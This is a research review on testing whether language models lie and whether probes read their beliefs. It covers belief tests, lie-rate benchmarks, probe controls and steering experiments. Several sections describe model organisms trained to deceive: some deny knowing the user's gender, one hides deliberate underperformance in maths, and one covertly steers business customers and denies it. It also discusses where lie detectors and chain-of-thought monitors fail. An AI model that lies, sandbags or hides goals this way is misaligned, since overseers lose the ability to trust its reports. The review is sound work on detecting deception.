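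The belief test can affect how honest a model appears. The paper lists lie rates for ten models, all from early 2025 or before, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores, with a correlation of −0.60. However, larger models also gave consistent neutral answers more often, so more of their answers could count as lies. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on 50 of 100 questions and a large one on 90, and each contradicts 40% of its beliefs under pressure. The small model tells 20 lies and the large one 36, although they are equally willing to lie. In another analysis, Ren and colleagues leave out the inconsistent cases, which avoids this problem.

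Other researchers ask the neutral question more times. For their persona tests, von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers from the ordinary assistant and called its consistent answer the "default belief". In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) kept a multiple-choice exam question only if the model chose the same letter in all ten neutral runs. They then added a hint, presented as an answer key, to make the model switch its answer.

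The number of runs determines how firm a belief must be to enter the test set.

| How often the model gives its favourite answer | Chance of giving it in 3 of 3 runs | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% of the time | 86% | 77% | 60% |

Requiring the same answer in all ten runs excludes most unstable answers, but it also excludes 40% of answers the model gives 95% of the time. The test set therefore provides little evidence about lies that contradict weaker beliefs.

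A looser rule would include answers that changed at random. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families. They first labelled the examples using signals such as whether the model's answer moved towards the user's opinion. But a hint sometimes changed an answer at random, in either direction, and this rule counted every random change towards the user's opinion as sycophancy. When a GPT-5 judge reviewed the examples with full information about how they had arisen, about 25% of the labels changed. For one kind of sycophancy, 46% were unstable.

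Errors in an answer key can also look like lies. The biological-weapon setting in Liars' Bench labels a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly when the same question appears harmless. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key. It disagreed with the key for 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies, probably because models change their answers more easily when a question is ambiguous or the key is wrong, so more of the bad questions end up labelled as lies.

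Repetition doesn't help if training has taught the model to answer the neutral question falsely. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied this with politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. A judge model from another developer labelled the answers, so the experiment used the judge's view of the facts in place of the tested model's belief. The tested models answered truthfully in some runs, which is evidence that they had the information but doesn't show what they believed in the other runs.

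### "I am Qwen"

Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. If a user asks the model what it is and it answers, "I am Qwen," the answer is false, but whether it is a lie depends on how we test what the model believes.

| Test | Evidence | Is "I am Qwen" a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| The model holds the contrary belief in some context | Without the prompt, it says that it is Gemini | Yes |
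| The ordinary assistant consistently says otherwise | The ordinary assistant says that it is Gemini | Yes |
| The model gives the contrary answer once the pressure is gone | Removing the prompt changes the answer | Yes, if the prompt counts as pressure |
| The context contains clear evidence for the belief | The prompt says that it is Qwen | No |
| The model knows in this context that the statement is false | It keeps calling itself Qwen when questioned | Probably not |

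Cooney and colleagues use the last test and say that Liars' Bench uses the first. Von Klinski and colleagues use the second. They apply it even when a statement agrees with the character the model is playing, because a falsehood may harm the user whether or not the model was in character. That is a good reason to flag the statement but a weaker reason to call it a lie, and they accept that such statements are not clear examples of deception.

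The third and fourth tests both come from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who count passing either one as sufficient for belief. If the prompt counts as both pressure and evidence, then by these tests Gemini believes both that it is Gemini and that it is Qwen. The experimenter has to decide whether the prompt is pressure or evidence, and more runs won't settle that question.

Their exam questions raise the same difficulty. An answer key that lists C pressures the model to answer C, but it is also good evidence that C is correct, so a model that switches may have changed its mind. Hollinsworth and colleagues reduce this problem with a follow-up question, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" If the model switched, "Yes" is false even if the key persuaded it. But the test then depends on what the model believes about its own behaviour, and the ten neutral runs show only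 what it would have answered, not whether it knows this.

Smith and colleagues think the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity. Only convincing contrary evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak made it drop the claim, whereas a simple request to stop role-playing almost always ended the roles from MASK. They rejected the explanation that Gemini was just obeying its system prompt, because the effect disappeared when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" or named an obviously fictional character.

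The model could also produce these results by just following instructions. The word "pretend" presents Qwen as a role, which the model can drop when a user asks who it really is, but a model told simply that it is Qwen hasn't been given a role to drop. The experiment shows that the two prompts produce different behaviour, but not that only one of them changes a belief.

If the scenario in a prompted test is unconvincing, the model may treat it as fiction, and if it is convincing, the model may come to believe what it says. To try to avoid both problems, Ren and colleagues exclude silly or plainly fictional scenarios and prompts that claim new evidence, and where possible they choose facts from the years covered by the model's training data. These precautions work best for facts such as the poverty rate, because a change of role gives the model no reason to doubt them. They work less well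 when the fact exists only in the scenario, as with the breach under the White House.

### Beliefs that appear in the reasoning

Cooney and colleagues looked for a model's belief in its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer, instead of inferring it from another conversation. They studied model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known trait. In a survey of seven existing families, they found little evidence that most of the organisms held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The training may have taught them only to produce certain sentences.

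Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new model organisms on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. In one group, for example, the models "know" that the user is female. When asked, they write in their reasoning that they know the user's gender and should deny knowing it, and then tell the user that they have no such information. The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning contained no clear sign of the hidden belief.

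The organisms learned this reasoning from examples, so it is not independent evidence. The researchers created the examples by instructing a model to reason explicitly about the user's gender, then removing the instruction. They acknowledge that the written reasoning may not reflect the underlying computation. They also tested whether the belief influenced new tasks. In one, the user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms assumed the trained gender in 60% of such cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. The corresponding Liars' Bench organism, trained to believe that the user is male, did so in 49%. Even a fully consistent model might not reach 100%, because gender is relevant to the tasks but the model doesn't have to use it.

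Cooney and colleagues then compared four detectors on these organisms and on prompted lies. The prompted test covered 31 models with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. The table gives median balanced accuracy for the organisms and for prompted lies by the models they were made from. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

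| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

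The fourth detector, a judge model that reads the chain of thought, reached 0.82 on the organisms. Cooney and colleagues call this score partly an artefact of their verification, which kept only lies where the model's reasoning revealed its belief. Smith and colleagues had warned that researchers can't use such labels to tell whether a detector finds deception in general or only deception that the model puts into words. The judge still scored lower on the organisms than on prompted lies by the two original Qwen models, where it reached 0.97 and 0.95.

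The AUROC in the first row was still above chance at 0.75, although the balanced accuracy was only 0.52. The difference comes from the cut-off, which the researchers set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary replies. If the probe catches 6% of an organism's lies at that cut-off and wrongly flags 2% of its honest statements, its balanced accuracy is (0.06 + 0.98)/2 = 0.52. A cut-off chosen for the organisms would give a higher balanced accuracy, but someone monitoring an unknown model could not choose one this way.

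Training alone can't explain the drop. When Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to make an ordinary Qwen hide the user's gender, the instruction-pair probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated questions scored 0.51, so both had trouble with this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its lower score on the trained organisms is more likely due to fine-tuning.

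Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues later got better results. They tested probes on seven of the same types of organism and one of their own, without showing the probes the reasoning. For the most flexible kind of probe, AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on one that underperforms in maths. They trained their probes on a much larger and more varied dataset, but they also filtered the test set, keeping only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged and honest denials that it did not. This removed many doubtful cases, so some of the improvement may come from the test set.

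### Test sets without mistaken beliefs

Belief and truth differ when the model is wrong. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question the assistant answered wrongly, because they wanted to know whether probes could recover knowledge that the model clearly had. In the remaining data, every honest answer is true and every lie is false, so a truth probe and a probe for the assistant's belief would get identical scores.

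This affects how to describe the best probe in their study. They designed it themselves and trained it on simple true and false statements and on questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt. The training labels recorded factual correctness, and in effect the test labels did too. The result is good evidence that the probe doesn't track the character's beliefs or instructions, but it is no evidence that the probe would track the assistant's belief if the assistant were mistaken.

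Cooney and colleagues' prompted test has the same limitation. They kept a trivia question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt, so their results for 31 models don't separate belief from truth. Detectors may also score higher on more capable models partly because the labels are better. If weaker models more often get a neutral question right by luck, more of their supposed lies will be ordinary mistakes, and even a perfect detector would score lower on those models.

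Ren and colleagues keep cases where the model's belief is mistaken. The ten-run rule does too, because it requires the model's ten answers to agree but not to be correct. For example, the Great Wall of China isn't visible from the Moon with the naked eye, but if a model said it was in all ten runs, the rule would keep the case.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Is the second answer true? | Is it a lie? |
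|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the last two rows can distinguish a truth probe from a belief probe. In the last row, a model that believes the myth denies it under pressure, so it lies by saying something true, like the prisoner in Sartre's story. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly allow for this in their definition of a knowing falsehood.

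Even when a test set includes mistaken beliefs, a single overall score can hide a probe's failure on them if they are rare. If the model is mistaken on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and lies and honest answers are equally common for both kinds of belief, a perfect truth probe gets an AUROC of 0.90 against labels for belief. It would look like an excellent belief probe, even though its AUROC on the mistaken beliefs alone would be 0.

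Keeping mistaken beliefs in the test set makes it harder to be sure what the model believed. A model that answers an obscure question correctly in every run almost certainly has the information, but one that repeats a popular myth in every run may believe the myth or just be reproducing what people often write. Ren and colleagues would count the repeated myth as a sincere mistake, whereas Zou and colleagues might call it dishonest. Von Klinski and colleagues discard mistaken beliefs, so they can be more confident that their labels match what the model believed, but they can no longer separate that belief from truth.

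Experimenters could also create mistaken beliefs on purpose, by fine-tuning a model on documents that present a false claim as true. Smith and colleagues see some promise in this, but the experimenter still has to check whether the model believes the documents, using the same methods as for any other belief. Implanting a belief also tends to fail more often when the claim is implausible.

### A failed detector or a wrong label

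When a detector disagrees with the labels, either could be wrong. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect lies, and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds. They suggest that the detectors may have learned superficial features of each setting, or that a model playing a company spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in the role. In the second case, some statements labelled as lies were sincere, and the detector had learned to recognise a change of context.

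Hollinsworth and colleagues faced the same choice with the organism that underperforms in maths, where their probe's AUROC was only 0.63. They argue that the probe was probably right and that the model did not necessarily believe it had a hidden goal when it denied having one. Cooney and colleagues had found that on 94% of new maths problems the organism reasoned about deliberately underperforming, but that doesn't establish what it believed in a conversation about its goals. When Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation before the denial, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

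That increase fits their explanation, because the example could have given the model a belief it previously lacked. But it fits equally well if the model had the belief all along. The probe was trained on statements contradicted by something earlier in the conversation, so it may have been able to detect the lie only once the conversation contained such a contradiction.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model organism provides a clearer case. It steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so, but behaves normally with users on a free plan. The probe separated the false denials to business customers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997. When the model denied the same goal to free users, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model, in its role for free users, "believes" it has no such goal. They have a reason independent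 of the probe, since their training kept the model's behaviour towards free users close to that of the original model. Under the any-context test that Cooney and colleagues attribute to Liars' Bench, the denials to free users would still be lies, and the probe would have missed 98% of them.

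## What would show that the model has and uses the probed belief

A probe can read information without showing that the model uses it, as it did with the secret bit in Jayabahu's game. A model could also use information without believing it, for example when it works out what a character would say. Showing that a probe has found a belief therefore requires separate evidence that the activations contain the information, that the model uses it, and that it plays the role that a belief would play in the model.

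### Can a probe read the information?

High accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this problem for probes that identify parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. They gave the same probe a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence, so "dog" might be tagged "adverb" wherever it appears. They reasoned that to learn these tags, a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

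They call the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random tags the probe's selectivity. Suppose two probes each get 90% of real tags right. One gets 40% of the random tags right and the other gets 80%, so their selectivities are 50 and 10 points. The second probe is good at memorising, so its 90% is weaker evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang's own results show a similar contrast:

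| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best model for one only memorises each word's tag, whereas in real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that got 74% of random tags right. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether randomness guarantees that the activations contain nothing about the control task.

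Memorisation is a smaller worry for a truth probe that works on new topics, because memorising which statements about cities are true doesn't help with animals. The bigger worry is that the probe tracks a rival concept such as common belief, which a control task can't rule out. Common belief isn't random, so a probe that tracked it could be just as selective as one that tracked truth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it says that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property, since they might encode only something that agrees with that property on the test.

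Some probes are the difference between two averages, computed on one dataset and applied to another, so they have little opportunity to memorise. For these, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses two controls, one with shuffled labels and one with random directions, and measures results against the spread of each control's scores. If random directions average an AUROC of 0.50, a probe's score of 0.75 is impressive when their standard deviation is 0.05, but less so when it is 0.15, because some random directions will then do about as well.

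### When the probe knows better than the output

A probe giving the right answer when the model gives the wrong one does not by itself show that the model knew the answer and lied. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both now very old. It compared the probability that each model's output gave to the correct answer with the probability that a linear probe gave it. The example below uses the paper's names with invented numbers.

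| Output's probability for the correct answer | Probe's probability for it | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.55 | Confabulation |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | Heterogeneity |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | "Deception" |

In every row, the probe counts as right and the output as wrong. But in the first row, the probe is doing little more than guessing. It does better than the output because it is unsure where the output is confidently wrong, a difference in calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy). Only the last row looks like a case where the model has the right answer but outputs a different one. Liu and colleagues point out that even this isn't enough for a lie, and they use the word "deception" only because earlier papers did.

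| GPT-J accuracy (%) | BoolQ (yes-no questions) | SciQ (science exams) | CREAK (factual claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. CREAK had a significant number, but the model's output on that dataset was no better than chance. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt format and expect that a better one would change the results, especially on CREAK. Many of the apparent deceptions may therefore be due to a poorly worded prompt.

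The SciQ result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the probe detects everything the model knows while the output reveals only part of it. Averaging the probe and the output beat the probe alone by almost two points, so the output contained information that the probe had missed. The probe also had an advantage in this comparison, because it had labelled training examples and the model had none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ.

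### Does the model use it?

To test whether a model uses what a probe reads, experimenters usually change the activations and watch the output. The simplest intervention replaces an activation *h* with *h* + *αw*, where *w* is the probe's direction and *α* sets the size of the change. Marks and Tegmark used this method to make LLaMA 2 label false statements as true.

A successful push shows that the direction can affect the output, but *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) notes that it doesn't show how many dimensions the mechanism occupies. The effect may not even be specific to that direction. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) pushed models towards the opposite answer to a question. Pushing along the probe's direction changed more answers than pushing at right angles to it, but the latter also changed a fair number, perhaps because any large push damages a model's reasoning. If,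 for example, the probe's direction flips 40% of answers and an unrelated one flips 30%, most of the effect may be unrelated to what the probe detects.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests directions for a person's year of birth by copying the value along a direction from one person's activation into another's. If the model uses that direction, the decade it predicts should move away from the second person's and towards the first person's. This test is harder to pass by accident, because general damage could change the original answer but would rarely produce the first person's decade.

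*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives a philosophical account of what such experiments need to show. On this account, a model uses the information an activation carries about a property if removing that information, while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, makes the model do worse at its task. It is hard to remove all of that information and nothing else. Nobody knows how the later layers extract it, so an intervention that removes only what one probe can extract may leave information that those layers can still use. Harding therefore requires the intervention to reduce the information available to every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers.

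The other condition is hard to meet because one activation carries information about many properties. In Harding's example, a model correctly chooses "waves" over "wave" to complete "The man with the children ___ at us". To test whether the model uses the fact that "man" is singular, an experimenter removes the information about number. If this also damages information about the sentence's structure, the model may choose the wrong verb for that reason. Removing "truth" could likewise remove some of the model's information about likelihood or negation.

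### Why a failed push proves little

The best direction for detecting a property is often a poor one for changing it. Suppose an activation has two entries, *t* + 2*n* and *n*, where *t* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *n* is noise that is either 1 or −1.

| Statement | *n* = 1 | *n* = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| False | (1, 1) | (−3, −1) |

A probe with direction (1, −2) cancels the noise and gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one −1. The difference between the average true activation and the average false one is (2, 0), which has an AUROC of only 0.75 when used as a probe. But suppose the model's later layers respond only to the first entry. Shifting an activation by length one along the average difference raises that entry by 1. The same shift along (1, −2) raises it by only 0.45 and lowers the second entry by 0.89, which may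 disturb something unrelated.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions between these two extremes:

*w* ∝ (Σ + *λI*)<sup>−1</sup> Δ*μ*

Here Δ*μ* is the difference between the averages, Σ describes how activations vary among true statements and among false ones, and *I* is the identity matrix. The resulting direction allows for this variation when *λ* is small and approaches the direction of Δ*μ* as *λ* grows. In the two-entry example, the direction is proportional to (1 + *λ*, −2), which is near the perfect probe when *λ* is small and approaches (1, 0) as *λ* grows.

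They compared the directions on three recent models, adjusting the pushes to disturb each model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for pushing was always closer to the difference between the averages than the best direction for detecting. The same pattern appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They computed these directions by formula, so a logistic regression probe might behave differently. Still, if a push along a probe's direction fails, the model may be using the same information along another direction.

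*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) lists further possible reasons for failure. The information may be spread over many directions or encoded non-linearly, the push may produce activations that never occur in normal use, or the probe may have found only part of what the model uses. Some pushes also have an unrealistic goal. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe detected whether a model would answer correctly, but pushing along directions chosen in seven different ways did not make it answer correctly more often. The evaluations were small, but the result isn't surprising, because a signal that indicates whether the model will answer correctly need not be what makes it answer correctly.

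### Changing the answer without changing the belief

Pushing along a direction can also change a model's output without affecting anything like a belief. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), pushing along one direction made models more likely to open with the words of a refusal, but they didn't always go on to refuse. The paper concludes that the direction shows where the model writes its commitment to refuse, not where it computes whether to refuse. Pushing along a direction for correctness did not appear to supply missing knowledge.

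Sadeghi and Becker found something similar when they pushed models towards "unknown" on factual questions. The models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers had varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had kept repeating the same wrong answer. The push rarely corrected a wrong answer.

A truth direction could work in the same superficial way. If a model has to label statements TRUE or FALSE, pushing its activations along the direction might just make the word "TRUE" more likely. To rule this out, an experimenter needs a task where the belief matters but the model doesn't have to state it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a hypothetical example in which it is raining and the model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Normally it recommends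 the umbrella. If it recommends the newspaper after an experimenter pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, that is much better evidence that the direction carries a belief.

Such tests are harder for beliefs than for grammar. If an experimenter changes the subject of a sentence from plural to singular, the model should replace "are" with "is". But the expected effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goal. If a model is trying to deceive someone about where Paris is, persuading it that Paris is in Spain might make it say that Paris is in France.

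### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein, the philosophers who tested truth probes on negation, propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for calling something inside a model belief-like.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. We ascribe beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. The standard doesn't apply to "humans have free will", where nobody can check the answer. For "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way", one suggested check is whether the model avoids being confident either way.

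Coherence requires the representation to treat related sentences consistently. A model that strongly believes "Paris is in France" should strongly disbelieve its negation, and it should believe "the cup is to the right of the dog" exactly as much as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The representation should also cover sentences joined by "and" or "or".

Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects. If the method works for cities and numbers, there is some hope that it will also work on questions whose answers nobody knows. The criterion of use requires the model to rely on the representation, as it would on a belief, when producing its output.

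Neither the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probes nor the coherence of contrast-consistent search was enough by itself to show that a model has and uses the probed belief. Marks and Tegmark's probe for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 is a better candidate. They computed it from affirmative and negated statements about cities by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

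| Standard | Evidence in its favour | What is missing or counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It classified simple statements about as well as logistic regression | Their simple statements don't separate truth from common belief |
| Coherence | Its training data included negated statements | Probes for more complex sentences worked better at later layers |
| Uniformity | It affected Spanish translations, although its training data was about cities | In this model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions |
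| Use | Pushing along it changed the model's TRUE and FALSE labels | Answers that depend on a fact without stating it |

The probe does well enough to take seriously, but uniformity is a weakness. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite Marks and Tegmark's work as evidence for use and as weak evidence against uniformity. The 70-billion-parameter model would do better on uniformity, since the two kinds of comparison shared a direction in that model.

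Harding also requires that a representation be capable of being wrong. Suppose a truth probe gives a high score to a popular myth. According to the labels, the probe is wrong, but it may have correctly detected that the model represents the myth as true. If so, pushing the activation towards "false" should also change the model's other answers that depend on the myth. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the requirement redundant, because a representation of truth can always assign the wrong truth-value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it, arguing that misrepresentation alone explains nothing. Even so, distinguishing the probe's errors from the model's helps an experimenter decide what to check when a probe disagrees with the labels.

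### Beliefs put there on purpose

One way to separate belief from truth is to give a model a false belief. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared persuasive system prompts, direct edits to the model's weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

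Slocum and colleagues measured the depth of a belief in three ways. They tested whether it carried over to related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They tested whether it held up when they told the model that someone had just trained it on a falsehood, or when another model argued against the claim for four turns. They also applied truth probes to the implanted claims.

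Prompted and fine-tuned models both used most of the claims in related tasks, but edited models generally didn't. Prompted models often gave up the claim when challenged, while fine-tuned models usually defended it. The exceptions were mostly glaring falsehoods. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

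Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. For most of them, it classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false. A probe that tracked truth about the world would not do this, so the result is good evidence that the probe tracks something about the model's own view. Most test sets can't provide this evidence because they contain too few mistaken beliefs.

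But the probe gave the same result for prompted models, which often abandoned the claim when challenged, so it may respond to whatever the model has been told to treat as true. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompted models don't really believe the claims. The models may instead believe them weakly, as a person might believe something they read once and drop it after a good objection. Resistance to challenge measures how firmly a model holds a belief as well as whether it has one, and a person who resisted every good counterargument would seem stubborn.

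Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then trained probes to tell false statements from true ones, including statements about a fact left out of training. The probes detected most of the false facts. The ones they missed were the most plausible, including all those about events after the model's training data ended. Slocum and colleagues caution that distinguishing an implanted claim from ordinary knowledge "does not necessarily imply disbelief". One such probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the generated documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

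### Beliefs and circuits

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* warns that deception may not correspond to any identifiable internal state, and the same may be true of beliefs. We ascribe beliefs and intentions to a whole system to make sense of what it does, whereas we use activations and circuits to describe how it computes. Sometimes the two descriptions match closely, as when a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request.

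The post borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A visitor who has toured a university's campus asks where the university is, as though it were another building. The university is how the parts the visitor has already seen are organised. Looking for the part of a network that contains its intention to deceive could be a similar mistake.

Detection could still be possible. The post also mentions gliders in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. A glider is a pattern that travels across the grid. No single cell stores a glider, but a program can easily find one by looking at the cells together. A probe might detect deception in the same way, although an irregular pattern would be much harder to find than a glider.

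In the comments, one reader worried about "the perfect being the enemy of the good", arguing that interpretability tools can already detect some cases where a model appears to believe one thing and say another, and that researchers can make progress on particular states without a general theory of how all such states relate to computation. One of the post's writers largely agreed, and conceded that a supervised probe for a specific bad behaviour might not need such a theory. But someone still has to define the behaviour, and defining lying requires defining belief.

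The same writer doubted that success with facts like "Paris is in France" would extend to a model's view that a safeguard is adequate. A model might also tell its user what they want to hear, regardless of whether it is true. This isn't lying, so a lie detector could miss it. A detector that catches only some cases is still useful if tests show which ones, even if nobody can say whether it detects a belief.

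The four standards don't settle what a belief is either, because they come largely from theories of human or ideal believers. Coherence draws on decision theory, where an ideal agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Accuracy resembles the principle of charity. The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis held that we can make sense of others only by assuming that they are right, or at least reasonable, about many things. Herrmann and Levinstein adapt these ideas because some of the usual evidence is missing. Researchers can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but this doesn't work with a model because it can't collect winnings. Uniformity has a more practical origin, since researchers would find it hard to read beliefs scattered across many directions, and a model that failed this standard might still have beliefs.

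## Whether the experiments corrected the concepts they began with

Herrmann and Levinstein published their four standards for belief in 2024, a year after they had shown that two kinds of probe fail on negated sentences. They write that the probes failed "because they didn't look for the right thing", and that this motivated a more careful set of requirements. An experiment seems to have corrected a concept here, which the strong form of the inheritance claim rules out. But the failed probes may only have led them back to ideas philosophers already had. Decision theorists have required degrees of belief to be coherent since the 1920s, and the link between belief and action is older still. We could find out by checking which distinctions people had drawn before the experiments.

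### Which distinctions came first

Recent work readily confirms the weak form of the claim, that the designer supplies the concept. In one experiment, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and then answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise gets right. This rule excludes lies the model tells without being instructed to, and training a probe on the resulting labels can't reveal the omission. The study also scores its probes on other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, although only Llama has data for all three extra kinds and Gemma has data for just one. A poor score there would give the researchers a reason to doubt that their rule had captured lying in general, so even a stipulated definition is open to some correction.

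The strong form is harder to judge. The table lists five distinctions that researchers now use and, for each, a result that made it hard to ignore.

| Distinction | Result that pressed it | Had anyone stated it before? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and prominent feature | Farquhar and colleagues, 2023: probes sorted film reviews by a random last word | Partly. In 2022, Burns and colleagues removed one such feature, the final "Yes" or "No" |
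| The model's belief and a character's | Farquhar and colleagues, 2023: probes followed Alice's opinion | Yes, in 2021, for the beliefs of a human observer |
| Truth and polarity | Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023: probes failed on negated statements | The difference in meaning, yes. A separate polarity-sensitive direction, apparently not |
| Truth and expected answer | Mallen and colleagues, 2023, and Jayabahu, 2026: probes trained where the two agree could follow either | Nearly. The 2021 report contrasted the truth with a person's answer, not with the model's planned output |
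| Falsehood and intent to deceive | Gupta and colleagues, 2026: probes flagged sarcasm and rehearsed lines | Yes, by philosophers, long before language models |

The distinction between a model's belief and somebody else's has the clearest history. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues separated what a predictor knows from what a person watching a camera feed would conclude, without running an experiment. A year later, in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, Collin Burns applied the same distinction to his own method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). He guessed that the models of the time might represent only "what a human would say is true" and have no separate belief of their own.

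Burns thought a model would have little use for representing whether a particular person, such as Bill Gates, would agree with a statement, unless someone prompted it to consider that. Farquhar and colleagues later wrote prompts that stated Alice's opinion, and their probes tracked it, but this result falls under Burns's exception. Their topic experiment is a harder test of his view because it left Alice's opinion implicit.

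The experiments showed when this distinction matters, though they didn't originate it. In the topic experiment, many CCS probes followed Alice's opinion on Chinchilla and none did on Mistral 7B. Nobody could have worked out either result just by thinking about translators and simulators.

Polarity is different. Logic determines that "not" reverses a truth-value, but not how a network stores the result. Nobody seems to have predicted that a model would have a separate polarity-sensitive direction before researchers found one in the data. Accounting for it soon became standard. For example, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a probe called Truth2D, designed to separate truth from polarity.

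The finding also helped clarify a distinction people had drawn in theory. In Jayabahu's analogy, the speaker's role in the secret-bit game corresponds to polarity, and the prescribed answer to the polarity-sensitive direction.

Label imbalance is a less clear case. Angsten and Hays noticed while trying to replicate the CCS paper that its method assumed balanced answers, and they published *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* in August 2023. Anyone could have found the flaw in 2022 with simple arithmetic. But measuring how much the imbalance matters required data, and the effect varied more than the arithmetic would suggest.

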